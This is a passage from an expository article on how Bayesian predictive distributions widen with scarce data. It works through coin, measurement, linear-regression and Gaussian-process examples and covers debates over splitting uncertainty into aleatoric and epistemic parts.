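# How Bayesian predictions widen when data is scarce, and what that tells a model about its own uncertainty

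## Predicting with every plausible parameter setting

Bayesian prediction averages the forecasts from every explanation the data leaves plausible. Bayesian statistics uses probability to describe uncertainty about fixed but unknown quantities, such as the bias of a coin, as well as about chance events. With little data, many explanations remain plausible and their forecasts differ, so the average is wide, meaning that it spreads its probability over many outcomes. As data accumulates, the plausible explanations become more alike, and the forecast narrows towards the spread caused by randomness in the world itself.

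Machine learning researchers care about this behaviour because training data is often scarce where mistakes are most serious. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) gives the examples of robotics, where expert demonstrations are expensive, and healthcare, where privacy rules and the rarity of some conditions limit the data a model can learn from. If forecasts reliably widened whenever there was too little data, a user could tell from the output how uncertain the model was, and then collect more data or hand the case to a person.

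### Prior, likelihood, posterior, prediction

A model here is a family of probability rules, and its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that specify one member of the family. A model of a coin flip has one parameter, the chance of heads. A neural network has one for each adjustable weight, so it can have billions.

The *prior*, p(θ), is the probability distribution over parameter settings before the model sees any data. The *likelihood*, p(D|θ), is the probability that a given setting assigns to the observed data D. Multiply the two for each setting, rescale the results so that they add up to one, and the outcome is the *posterior*, the distribution over settings after the data has come in:

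p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Prior and posterior both concern hypotheses. A forecast concerns future data, and Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, notes for an MIT statistics course, tell students to keep the two apart. The bridge between them is the *predictive distribution* of a future observation y:

p(y|D) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ|D) dθ

To get the probability of y, we multiply the probability each parameter setting gives to y by that setting's posterior weight, then add up the results. The integral does this addition for parameters that vary continuously.

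The University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian inference and prediction* derives the formula from two elementary rules. The sum rule introduces θ by adding up the joint probability of y and θ over all values of θ. The product rule then splits that joint probability into p(y|θ, D) and p(θ|D). Dropping D from the first factor assumes that, once the parameters are fixed, past data gives no further information about the next observation. This is true for repeated tosses of one coin, but not for a card with one black and one white face, because seeing the black side determines the colour of the other.

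The usual alternative is a *plug-in prediction*, made by finding the setting that fits best and forecasting as if it were true. An ordinary trained neural network predicts this way.

### Two coins

Suppose a drawer holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers, identical to look at. One kind lands heads with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.9. Someone draws a coin, tosses it twice and gets two heads. The fair coin gives that result a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the biased coin gives it 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior weights are 0.25/1.06 ≈ 0.236 for the fair coin and 0.81/1.06 ≈ 0.764 for the biased one. The predictive probability of heads on the third toss is then

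0.5 × 0.236 + 0.9 × 0.764 ≈ 0.81.

The plug-in prediction for heads is 0.9, because the biased coin fits two heads better than the fair coin does. This ignores the almost one-in-four chance that the coin on the table is fair. The plug-in prediction therefore gives tails a 10% chance, while averaging over both coins gives 19%.

The "best-fitting" parameter setting can mean the one with the highest likelihood or the one with the highest posterior probability, and these can differ. In *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors*, Orloff and Bloom (2014) use a drawer with two fair coins, two that land heads with probability 0.6 and one that does so with probability 0.9. After a coin drawn at random lands heads once, the 0.9 coin has the highest likelihood, but the 0.6 kind has the highest posterior probability (0.39 against 0.29 for the 0.9 kind) because the drawer held more of them. A plug-in forecast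 of heads on the next flip is therefore 0.9 if we choose by likelihood and 0.6 if we choose by posterior probability. Averaging over all three kinds, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives 0.65 without requiring that choice.

### Noise and ignorance

A forecast can be wide because of *aleatoric uncertainty*, which would remain even if the parameters were known exactly, or *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from not knowing them and which more data can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

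The predictive probability alone cannot separate the two. Before any toss, the two-coin drawer yields a forecast of 0.7 for heads. A coin that certainly has a 0.7 chance of heads yields the same forecast, with nothing left to learn. To tell these cases apart one has to look at how the individual parameter settings differ, and the law of total variance does so:

Var(y|D) = E[Var(y|θ)] + Var(E[y|θ])

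The outer average and outer variance on the right are both taken over the posterior. The first term is the average noise variance across parameter settings, and the second is the variance of their mean predictions. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues use the first term to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the second to measure epistemic uncertainty in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017).

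If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a coin with chance p of heads has variance p(1−p). This gives the following split.

| Tosses seen | Weight on the 0.9 coin | Forecast for heads | Total variance | Average noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.040 |
| Two heads | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.157 | 0.128 | 0.029 |
| One head, one tail | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.031 |
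| Ten heads | 0.997 | 0.90 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.0004 |

After ten heads, the disagreement is almost gone, and what remains is the noise of a 0.9 coin. One head and one tail also reduce the disagreement, but they make the forecast wider than it was with no data because they shift weight towards the fair coin, which is the noisier of the two. So forecasts narrow on average over the data a model predicts, but a particular data set can widen them. Total width is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

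### The entropy version, and the quarrel over it

Variance suits numbers. For class labels such as "cat", "dog" and "truck", most researchers use entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has an equal share. Two equally likely labels have an entropy of one bit. The split has the same shape as before:

H[p(y|D)] = E[H[p(y|θ)]] + I(y; θ|D)

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which represents the aleatoric part. The remaining term is the *mutual information* between the next observation and the parameters, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in classification. It equals the amount one more observation would reveal about θ on average, and it is zero when every parameter setting makes the same prediction.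 In the two-coin case, the total before any toss is 0.88 bits, of which 0.73 is aleatoric and 0.15 epistemic. After two heads, the total falls to 0.71 bits, of which 0.59 is aleatoric and 0.12 epistemic.

Separating mutual information from total uncertainty can help in choosing training data. Depeweg and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network on 750 points that clustered in three regions, with noise that varied from place to place. Mutual information was high in the sparse regions between the clusters, but total uncertainty failed to pick them out. They then added training points over 150 rounds, using one measure or the other to select them. Selecting by mutual information gave a better average log-probability on held-out data than selecting by total uncertainty (−1.79 against −1.92), and the gap was larger on a simulated control problem (1.18 against 0.57). On a third task, where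 the two quantities rose and fell together, the choice of measure made almost no difference.

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the algebra but dispute whether mutual information should be called "epistemic uncertainty". Their simplest case is a coin about which there is no information, so every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The formula counts 0.28 bits of the uncertainty as epistemic and 0.72 as aleatoric, although one would expect nearly all of it to be epistemic. The epistemic term reaches its maximum of one bit when the coin is certain to have either two heads or two tails, with both equally likely, even though this involves knowing a good deal about the coin. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

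They also object to adding the terms up. The aleatoric term is an average over the settings that the data has not yet excluded, so it is a guess, and a poor one when data is scarce. When they trained image classifiers on growing shares of two standard data sets, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three out of four cases, although the noise in the images had not changed. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that with finite data, the two terms are only estimates of how much uncertainty unlimited data would leave and how much it would remove, and that these estimates can be far off.

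One response is to go back to variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) applies the variance split to each class label separately, arguing that this avoids the objections to mutual information. It avoids some of them. For instance, sliding a belief along the scale without changing its spread changes mutual information but not the variance split's disagreement term. But the complaint about complete ignorance still applies. For the coin about which nothing is known, the variance split gives 1/6 to noise and 1/12 to disagreement, while the two-heads-or-two-tails model still scores higher on disagreement, at 1/4.

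More recently, Young (2026) objected to the word "reducible" in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Young imagines a world with two locations and a hidden bit. Labels at the first location are fair coin flips independent of the bit, and labels at the second are equal to it. If all the training data comes from the first location, the mutual information for a question about the second stays at one bit however much data arrives. A single observation from the second location reduces it to zero. A defender can reply that "reducible" only meant reducible by some data. Young answers that this gives up the textbook definition, under which more of the same data reduces the uncertainty. That answer seems right, so any claim that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with data has to specify which data.

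The label "aleatoric" also depends on modelling choices. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is available, in which case the apparent noise was missing information. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) accordingly treats the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, relative to the choice of model and input features.

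In practice, nobody can average over every setting of a large network, so researchers use a handful of samples. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that with N samples, some combinations of the aleatoric and epistemic terms cannot occur when the average entropy is below log(2)/N. For very confident predictions, the aleatoric term then has to exceed the epistemic one, regardless of what the network has learned. The exact boundary is proven for two classes; for more, it is a conjecture supported by simulations. With five or ten networks, a small epistemic term may therefore partly reflect the number of samples.

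These points don't make the formulas wrong, but they suggest that the formulas measure only how far the plausible parameter settings disagree, and that inferring ignorance from that disagreement needs separate evidence.

### Calibration

That evidence has to come from outside the model. The most common test is for *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

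If we repeat the two-coin experiment many times and keep the runs that begin with two heads, the third toss comes up heads in about 81% of them, which matches the averaged forecast. The plug-in forecast of 90% is overconfident. But the averaged forecast is only this accurate because the prior matches the drawer. If the drawer holds nine fair coins for every biased one and the model keeps its equal prior, the forecast after two heads is still 81%, while the true frequency drops to about 61%. The variance terms also stay the same, at 0.128 for noise and 0.029 for disagreement. Simeone and Romano similarly regard mutual information as a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if both the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

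A forecaster who gives 0.7 to every untossed coin from the original drawer is perfectly calibrated over many draws, even though 0.7 is wrong for each individual coin. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a model separates noise from ignorance, just as a sensible-looking split between the two doesn't show that the model is calibrated. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further, arguing that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a model.

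In the drawer example, counting the coins gives the prior. A neural network's prior is usually chosen for convenience, the true process may lie outside the model family, and the average over parameter settings is an approximation. It is therefore unclear whether the width of a prediction still measures uncertainty due to missing knowledge.

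## Exact calculations in simple models

In the drawer of two coins, the chance of heads could only be 0.5 or 0.9. Most unknown quantities can take any value in a range, so averaging over parameter settings requires an integral, which nobody can solve exactly for most models. For coin flips, repeated measurements and straight-line fits, we can solve it by hand and calculate, at each sample size, how much of the predictive distribution's width comes from having limited data.

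### A coin of unknown bias

Let θ be a coin's chance of heads, with a uniform prior, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. A particular sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Because the prior is flat, the posterior is proportional to the same expression, and the forecast for heads is the average of θ under it:

P(heads) = ∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ / ∫ θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ

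Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and both have the form ∫ θᵃ(1−θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b! / (a+b+1)!, where a! means a × (a−1) × … × 1. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

P(heads) = (k+1)/(n+2).

After two heads in two tosses, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 3/4 that the next toss is heads, while the plug-in prediction is 1.

The rule grew out of an essay by Thomas Bayes, which Richard Price published in 1764 after Bayes's death, and a 1774 memoir by Laplace, who seems to have worked independently (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). The memoir was the first widely read account of "inverse probability", or reasoning from outcomes back to their causes (Stigler 1986, *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*). Laplace later applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day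 at 1,826,214 to one. The figure attracted much ridicule, although Laplace knew that the rule leaves out whatever else we know about the sun.

Rewriting the rule shows what the prior contributes:

(k+1)/(n+2) = [n/(n+2)] × (k/n) + [2/(n+2)] × ½

The forecast is a weighted average of the observed frequency and one half, equal to the frequency of heads after adding one extra head and one extra tail to the data. With 7 heads in 10 tosses the forecast is 0.667, with 70 in 100 it is 0.696, and with 700 in 1,000 it is almost exactly 0.7.

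For a single toss, this pull towards one half is the only visible effect of having little data. A toss has two outcomes, so one number, the posterior mean m of θ, fixes the whole predictive distribution. The spread of the posterior around m does not affect the forecast, which is why an untossed coin from the drawer and a coin certain to have a 0.7 chance of heads had the same forecast. The spread appears only when the variance is split into its parts. The total variance is m(1−m) and the posterior variance of θ is m(1−m)/(n+3), so uncertainty about θ accounts for 1/(n+3) of the total. That share is 1/3 before any toss and 1/13 after 7 heads in 10 tosses.

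### Predicting several tosses at once

The spread of the posterior affects a forecast that covers more than one toss. Laplace treated such questions as a separate problem in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1778), where he set out to calculate the probability of events made up of simple events whose own probabilities are unknown.

Suppose we want to predict the number of heads in the next N tosses. If we knew θ, the number would have mean Nθ and variance Nθ(1−θ). The law of total variance then gives the two parts of the predictive variance:

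noise: N × E[θ(1−θ)]
disagreement: N² × Var(θ)

The noise term grows in proportion to N because lucky and unlucky tosses partly cancel. An error in θ affects every toss in the same direction, so nothing cancels, and the disagreement term grows with N². Putting in the posterior variance m(1−m)/(n+3) and adding up, we get

Var(heads in N tosses) = N m(1−m) × (n+2+N)/(n+3).

The full predictive distribution is the *beta-binomial*, so named because it averages binomial distributions, which describe the number of heads when θ is known, over a bell-like or lopsided curve on the interval from 0 to 1 called a beta distribution. With a uniform prior the posterior is the beta distribution with parameters a = k+1 and b = n−k+1. The formula, which Lancaster University's *Week 3* derives for students of Bayesian prediction, is

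P(j heads in N tosses) = C(N, j) × B(a+j, b+N−j) / B(a, b)

where C(N, j) counts the orders in which j heads can occur and B(a, b) is the integral of θᵃ⁻¹(1−θ)ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1.

For the next 100 tosses, the results are as follows.

| Heads seen | Forecast for the next toss | Expected heads in the next 100 | Standard deviation | Share of variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 0 | 0.500 | 50.0 | 29.2 | 98% |
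| 7 in 10 | 0.667 | 66.7 | 13.8 | 89% |
| 70 in 100 | 0.696 | 69.6 | 6.4 | 50% |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.700 | 70.0 | 4.8 | 9% |

A plug-in forecast with θ = 0.7 has a standard deviation of 4.6 in each of the last three rows. This is nearly right after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, but too small by a factor of three after 7 heads in 10.

The last column gives the share of the variance that comes from disagreement, which is N/(N+n+2), where n is the number of tosses already seen and N is the number to be predicted. Whether the data is scarce therefore depends on how n compares with N. Ten tosses are plenty for predicting one more, where disagreement contributes 8% of the variance, but far too few for predicting a hundred, where it contributes 89%.

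In a blog post, Cook applies the same numbers to a medical pilot study in which a treatment helps 7 out of 10 patients. If the success rate were known to be 0.7, we could be fairly confident of 60 to 80 successes among the next 100 patients. Averaging over the plausible rates widens the likely range to about 30 to 100. Cook describes the unknown rate with a beta distribution centred on 0.7, rather than the 0.667 a uniform prior would give, so the example shows the widening without the pull towards one half. The effect already appears with two patients. The plug-in probability that the treatment helps both is 0.7² = 0.49, while Cook's averaged probability is 0.51, because a success with the first patient is evidence for a higher rate.

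At the other end of the table, before any toss, every count of heads from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar assumption about an urn with a fixed number of balls, treating every possible split between black and white as equally likely. He asked for the chance that the next ball is black after a run of m black ones. The answer is (m+1)/(m+2), whatever the size of the urn, which matches Laplace's rule for the coin. Zabell explains that the two problems agree because in both, every count is equally likely beforehand and the order of the results carries no information. Together these conditions fix the probability of every sequence, and so they produce Laplace's rule. The rule therefore doesn't depend on a coin having a hidden "true chance of heads", and it can be stated entirely in terms of things that could be counted.

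### What the uniform prior rules out

The plug-in forecast looks especially bad after a run of heads with no tails. After ten heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting θ is 1, so the plug-in forecast is 100 heads in the next 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of zero. The averaged forecast is 91.7 heads, with a standard deviation of 8.1.

After 10 heads in a row, the averaged forecast puts the chance that the next 11 tosses all land heads at 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 21/22. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 11/22, or one half. In general, after n heads in a row, the chance that the next n+1 tosses all land heads is only one half, however large n is. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the long argument over this result. The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that such low confidence in a general law does not correspond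 to anybody's actual beliefs. The low confidence comes from the uniform prior on θ, which gives zero probability to the single value θ = 1. A law without exceptions therefore starts with probability zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

As a remedy, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932 putting half of the prior probability on θ = 1 and spreading the other half evenly. After ten heads, the posterior probability of "always heads" is then 11/12. Compared with a uniform prior, this raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.917 to 0.993, and the probability that the next 11 tosses are all heads from 0.50 to 0.96.

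Both priors are reasonable ways to express ignorance about a coin, or about whether all ravens are black, yet they give very different forecasts after the same ten observations. With so little data, the prior largely determines how wide the forecast is.

### Repeated measurements

Now suppose someone weighs an object n times on a scale whose random errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The true weight μ is unknown, and we want to predict the next reading.

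Start with the case where σ is known, perhaps from the manufacturer, and the prior for μ is flat. Multiplying the n normal likelihoods adds up their exponents, and a sum of squares around the individual readings equals a constant plus n times the squared distance from their average ȳ. The posterior for μ is therefore normal, with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n. The next reading is μ plus a fresh error, and the two are independent, so their variances add:

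Var(next reading) = σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

The predictive variance is twice the noise variance with one reading, 10% above it with ten, and 1% above it with a hundred. A derivation from Lancaster University gives the same factor for counts, such as the number of calls a switchboard receives in an hour. With a very weak prior and an average count of ȳ over n periods, the predictive variance is ȳ + ȳ/n, while the plug-in prediction has a variance of only ȳ.

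A flat prior over all possible weights is not a proper probability distribution, because its total is infinite, and it yields no forecast before the first reading. A normal prior with variance σ₀² avoids this. The posterior variance of μ becomes 1/(1/σ₀² + n/σ²), which starts at σ₀² and approaches σ²/n once the data outweighs the prior. Precision is the reciprocal of variance, and in this model each reading adds 1/σ² to it. Neither formula contains the readings, so with known noise, one can calculate how wide the forecast will be before taking any measurements.

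### When the noise is unknown too

In practice people usually estimate the noise from the same readings, using the sample standard deviation

s = √[Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n−1)].

A plug-in forecast would put s in the place of σ. To average instead, we need a prior for σ as well, and the standard "reference" choice, meant to add as little information as possible, is flat in μ and in the logarithm of σ. Averaging over both unknowns turns the normal distribution into a *Student t*, which looks like a normal curve with thicker tails. It has n−1 "degrees of freedom", a number that sets the thickness of the tails, and its squared scale is s²(1 + 1/n). A 95% prediction interval then extends on each side of ȳ by

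t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the point that a Student t variable with n−1 degrees of freedom exceeds, in either direction, 5% of the time.

| Readings | 95% half-width, known noise | 95% half-width, unknown noise | New readings within 1.96s of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.40σ | 15.56s | 64% |
| 3 | 2.26σ | 4.97s | 77% |
| 5 | 2.15σ | 3.04s | 85% |
| 10 | 2.06σ | 2.37s | 91% |
| 30 | 1.99σ | 2.08s | 94% |
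| Unlimited | 1.96σ | 1.96s | 95% |

The last column shows how often the plug-in interval, which extends 1.96s on each side of the sample mean at every sample size, contains a new reading. With three readings, the intended 95% coverage falls to 77%.

Most of the extra width comes from the unknown noise. With three readings, not knowing the mean widens the interval by 15%, while not knowing the noise more than doubles it, because s is a very unreliable estimate of σ with so few readings. About 22% of the time, three readings lie so close together that s is less than half of σ. With ten readings, this happens about 1% of the time. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia illustrate the same point with a plot of the joint posterior, where the plausible values of the mean and variance cover a wide range even at moderate n. The notes advise students to remember this when someone claims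 to have "fit a Gaussian" (a normal distribution).

The tails thicken because the forecast is an average of normal curves with different spreads, and far from the centre only the widest curves contribute. Suppose σ is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. A reading more than 6 units from the mean is practically impossible if σ is 1 and has a 4.6% probability if σ is 3, so its overall probability is 2.3%. A single normal curve with the same overall variance gives only 0.7%. The Student t distribution averages normal curves over a continuous range of spreads. With three readings, it puts about 1% of its probability more than ten scale units from the centre, where a normal distribution puts about 10⁻²³.

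With three or fewer readings, the forecast's tails are so thick that its variance is infinite, and the law of total variance cannot split it into noise and disagreement. The table therefore gives interval widths. At n = 5 the variance is finite and equals 2.4s², compared with 1.2σ² when the noise is known.

In this model, the 95% intervals contain 95% of new readings for every object and every scale, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, provided the errors are independent and normal. This is because the difference between a new reading and ȳ, divided by s√(1 + 1/n), follows the same Student t distribution whatever the true values of μ and σ. In the drawer example, by contrast, the averaged forecast was calibrated only if the prior matched the drawer. Only a few models with matching priors have this exact coverage, and it does not hold separately for each set of readings. Three readings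 can agree by luck, which makes s small and the interval too narrow, with no sign of the problem in the data.

Better forecasts of this kind can also improve decisions. Minka (1998), in *Inferring a Gaussian distribution*, derives the exact predictive distribution for readings with several components. In a simulated classification task, this distribution performs better than either maximum-likelihood or unbiased estimates of the parameters.

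### Fitting a straight line

In the coin and weighing examples, every observation tells us about the same unknown quantity. Most machine learning problems have inputs, and an observation at one input may reveal little about another. The simplest model with this feature is linear regression, where

y = θᵀφ(x) + noise.

Here φ(x) is a list of numbers computed from the input x, θ is a list of unknown weights, and θᵀφ(x) means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For a straight line, φ(x) = (1, x), and the two weights are the line's height at x = 0 and its slope. We can get curves by replacing (1, x) with powers of x or a row of overlapping bump-shaped functions of x, and the algebra stays the same.

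Suppose the noise is normal with known variance σ², and the prior for θ is normal with covariance matrix S₀. (A covariance matrix lists the variance of each weight and how the errors in different weights move together.) The logarithm of the posterior is then the sum of two quadratic expressions in θ, one from the prior and one from the data. A quadratic logarithm means a normal distribution, and we can read off its covariance from the terms that contain θ twice:

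S = (S₀⁻¹ + σ⁻² Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹

This is the matrix version of adding precisions. The height of the fitted curve at a new input x is a weighted sum of the entries of θ, so its variance is φ(x)ᵀSφ(x). Fresh noise adds σ², and the predictive variance is

σ² + φ(x)ᵀSφ(x).

The first term is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. Only the second depends on where we ask.

Take five measurements, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a flat prior. The sum of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ has the number of points, 5, and the sum of the squared inputs, 10, on its diagonal, and zeros elsewhere because the inputs balance around zero. Inverting it gives a variance of σ²/5 for the height at zero and σ²/10 for the slope. The predictive variance at x is therefore

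σ²(1 + 1/5 + x²/10).

The predictive variance is 1.2σ² at x = 0, the same as for five weighings of one object. It rises to 11.2σ² at x = 10, because an error in the slope is multiplied by ten in the predicted height.

More data narrows the forecast everywhere, but how much depends heavily on where the data lies. The table gives the predictive variance in multiples of σ².

| Measurements | At x = 0 | At x = 2 | At x = 10 |
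|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 1.20 | 1.60 | 11.20 |
| One more at x = 0 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 11.17 |
| One more at x = 10 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.91 |
| Ten at each original input | 1.02 | 1.06 | 2.02 |

For a prediction at x = 10, a single measurement there reduces the uncertainty slightly more than 45 extra measurements at the old inputs would. Whether data is scarce therefore depends on how much of it lies near the input in question, which can be very little even in a large data set.

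The reason is visible in the formula for adding one measurement. Write V(x) for the variance of the curve's height at x, and C(x, x′) for the covariance of the heights at x and x′, which measures how far an error at one input goes along with an error at the other. After a new measurement at x′, the variance at x becomes

V(x) − C(x, x′)² / (V(x′) + σ²).

The amount subtracted is a square divided by a positive number, so it is never negative. A new observation therefore cannot widen a forecast anywhere in this model. In the two-coin drawer, by contrast, seeing one head and one tail did widen the forecast. The reduction is large when the heights at x and x′ are strongly linked, and zero when they are unrelated.

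Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, use this model as their theoretical starting point and note that the predictive variance tends to σ² as data accumulates. This holds only if the data informs every weight. If all the measurements were taken at x = 0, they would determine the line's height there but give no information about its slope. With a prior variance of v for the slope, the epistemic variance at x = 10 would never fall below 100v, however many measurements were taken. The same thing happens in Young's world of two locations.

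When the noise level is unknown, the prediction again follows a Student t distribution. Gundersen's *Bayesian Linear Regression* gives the full derivation, using a joint prior over the weights and the noise. For the five-point line with the standard reference prior, fitting two weights leaves only three degrees of freedom. The 95% prediction interval then has a half-width of about 3.5s at x = 0 and 10.7s at x = 10, where s is now the estimated standard deviation of the points around the line.

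When the noise is known, the values of y don't affect any of these widths. They move the fitted line, but S depends only on the inputs. This helps in planning experiments, since one can compare the value of measuring at different inputs before measuring anything. It also means that the widths don't reflect whether a line describes the data well. If the five points lay on an obvious curve, the variance at x = 10 would still be 11.2σ².

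### Error bars and the density of the data

In *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995) studied how closely these widths follow the amount of nearby data in regression with fixed features, such as a row of bump-shaped functions. They proved that, with known noise, removing data can never narrow an error bar, so the width computed from any single data point is an upper limit on the width computed from all the data.

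Let σ² be the noise variance and rσ² the prior variance at some input. One measurement there reduces the epistemic variance from rσ² to σ²r/(1+r), which is less than σ² however vague the prior was. The total predictive variance at a data point, which includes the noise variance, is therefore below 2σ². How far this reduction extends to either side depends on the prior covariance between neighbouring inputs.

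Williams and colleagues found that where data is dense, the epistemic variance is approximately inversely proportional to the density of the training inputs. The simplest case is a model that divides the inputs into separate bins and learns one height for each. The nᵢ points in a bin act as repeated measurements of its height, so with a weak prior the height has variance σ²/nᵢ. The argument is less exact for overlapping features. It treats the prediction at x as a weighted average of the observed values and assumes that nearly all the weight falls close to x.

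One check of the link between epistemic variance and data density used inputs drawn from a distribution with two humps. Three regression models learned from 1,000 points. Each had a constant and 16 fixed features, which were Gaussian bumps in one model, S-shaped steps in another and powers of x in the third. A neural network with two hidden units learned a sine curve with added noise from 200 points. In all four cases, a plot of one divided by the epistemic variance closely resembled the two-humped density. The network's result is weaker evidence than the exact results for the regression models, because its calculation approximated the posterior over the weights by a normal distribution.

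The paper shows that the law is of limited use for detecting ignorance. It holds only where data is plentiful, where the epistemic term is tiny compared with the noise. In sparse regions, where the epistemic term matters, the weighted average includes distant observations and the proportionality fails, so the error bars still widen but their width no longer measures data density.

Williams and colleagues also point out a problem with assuming the same noise everywhere. If there are a thousand measurements in one region and only one in another, the thousand determine the estimate of the noise variance σ². If that estimate is small, the error bar at the lone point is small too, because the total variance there cannot exceed 2σ². The model then makes a highly confident prediction in a region where it has only one measurement. If the noise could differ between regions, that measurement would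 be almost no evidence of low noise there, and the error bar would be much wider. In the weighing example, too, uncertainty about the noise added far more width at small n than uncertainty about the mean. A constant-noise model removes that contribution because it applies the noise level estimated in the dense region to the sparse one.

### Gaussian processes

The features φ appear in the formula for adding one measurement only through the variances and covariances of heights, so one can skip the features and choose the covariances directly. The result is a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions under which the heights at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the prior covariance between the heights at x and x′.

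With n measurements, let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, let **k** be the list of kernel values between the new input x and each training input, and let I be the identity matrix. The predictive variance is

σ² + k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**.

The first two terms are the noise and the prior variance. The last is the amount by which the data reduces the variance. For a single measurement, it is the squared covariance divided by a variance plus noise, as before. If x has zero covariance with every training input, **k** contains only zeros, so the last term is zero. The variance of the height then equals its prior value, as Williams and colleagues noted for regression with fixed features.

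A common kernel is v × exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs, v is the prior variance of the function and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. Take v = 1, ℓ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. One measurement reduces the epistemic variance from 1 to 0.09 at the place of the measurement. The variance is 0.29 at a distance of 0.5, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. If we repeat the measurement a hundred times at the same place, the variance there falls to 0.001, but at a distance of 2 it is still 0.98, because the function's values at the two places are only weakly correlated. For the straight line, by contrast, ten times as much data at the old inputs greatly improved the prediction at x = 10, because a line has only two unknowns and every measurement away from zero gives information about its slope.

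The kernel determines whether forecasts are narrow near the training data and return to the prior's full uncertainty elsewhere. With k(x, x′) = a + bxx′, the Gaussian process is a Bayesian straight-line model, and its variance keeps growing outside the data. With a kernel that repeats every 24 hours, a measurement at noon today narrows the forecast for noon next month as much as it narrows the forecast for today. Some regression models with fixed features even give narrower forecasts far from their data, which is one of the problems of choosing a wrong model or prior.

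The distance at which confidence should fade is also an assumption. Doubling ℓ in the example, with the same single measurement, lowers the epistemic variance at a distance of 2 from 0.98 to 0.67. With no data at that distance, we can't tell which value is right.

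## Theorems on how uncertainty shrinks with data

Epistemic uncertainty falls on average over data drawn from the model's own predictions, although a particular observation can raise it. In the two-coin drawer, one head and one tail widened the forecast, but no observation can do so in straight-line regression with known noise. The rule holds for any prior and any likelihood, including a neural network's, as long as the posterior is exact and the observations are independent given the parameters.

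### The fall on average

Suppose a model has seen data D and is about to see one more observation, y′. Let f be any quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the mean prediction at some input. The law of total variance, applied to f and y′, gives

Var(f|D) = E[Var(f|D, y′)] + Var(E[f|D, y′])

where the outer average and outer variance run over the values of y′ that the model predicts. The left side is the variance now, and the first term on the right is the variance the model should expect to have after seeing y′. The last term is the variance of the updated estimate of f, which cannot be negative. The expected variance therefore never exceeds the present one, and the reduction depends on how far y′ is likely to move the estimate.

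For a case where one observation raises the variance, take a coin that has landed tails eight times in a row. With a uniform prior, the posterior for its chance of heads is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0082. Another tail would lower the variance to 0.0069, but a head would raise it to 0.0124. The model gives heads a 10% chance, so the expected variance after the toss is

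0.1 × 0.0124 + 0.9 × 0.0069 ≈ 0.0074.

The rise after a head is reasonable because eight tails suggested a chance of heads close to zero, and the head makes a wide range of higher values plausible again.

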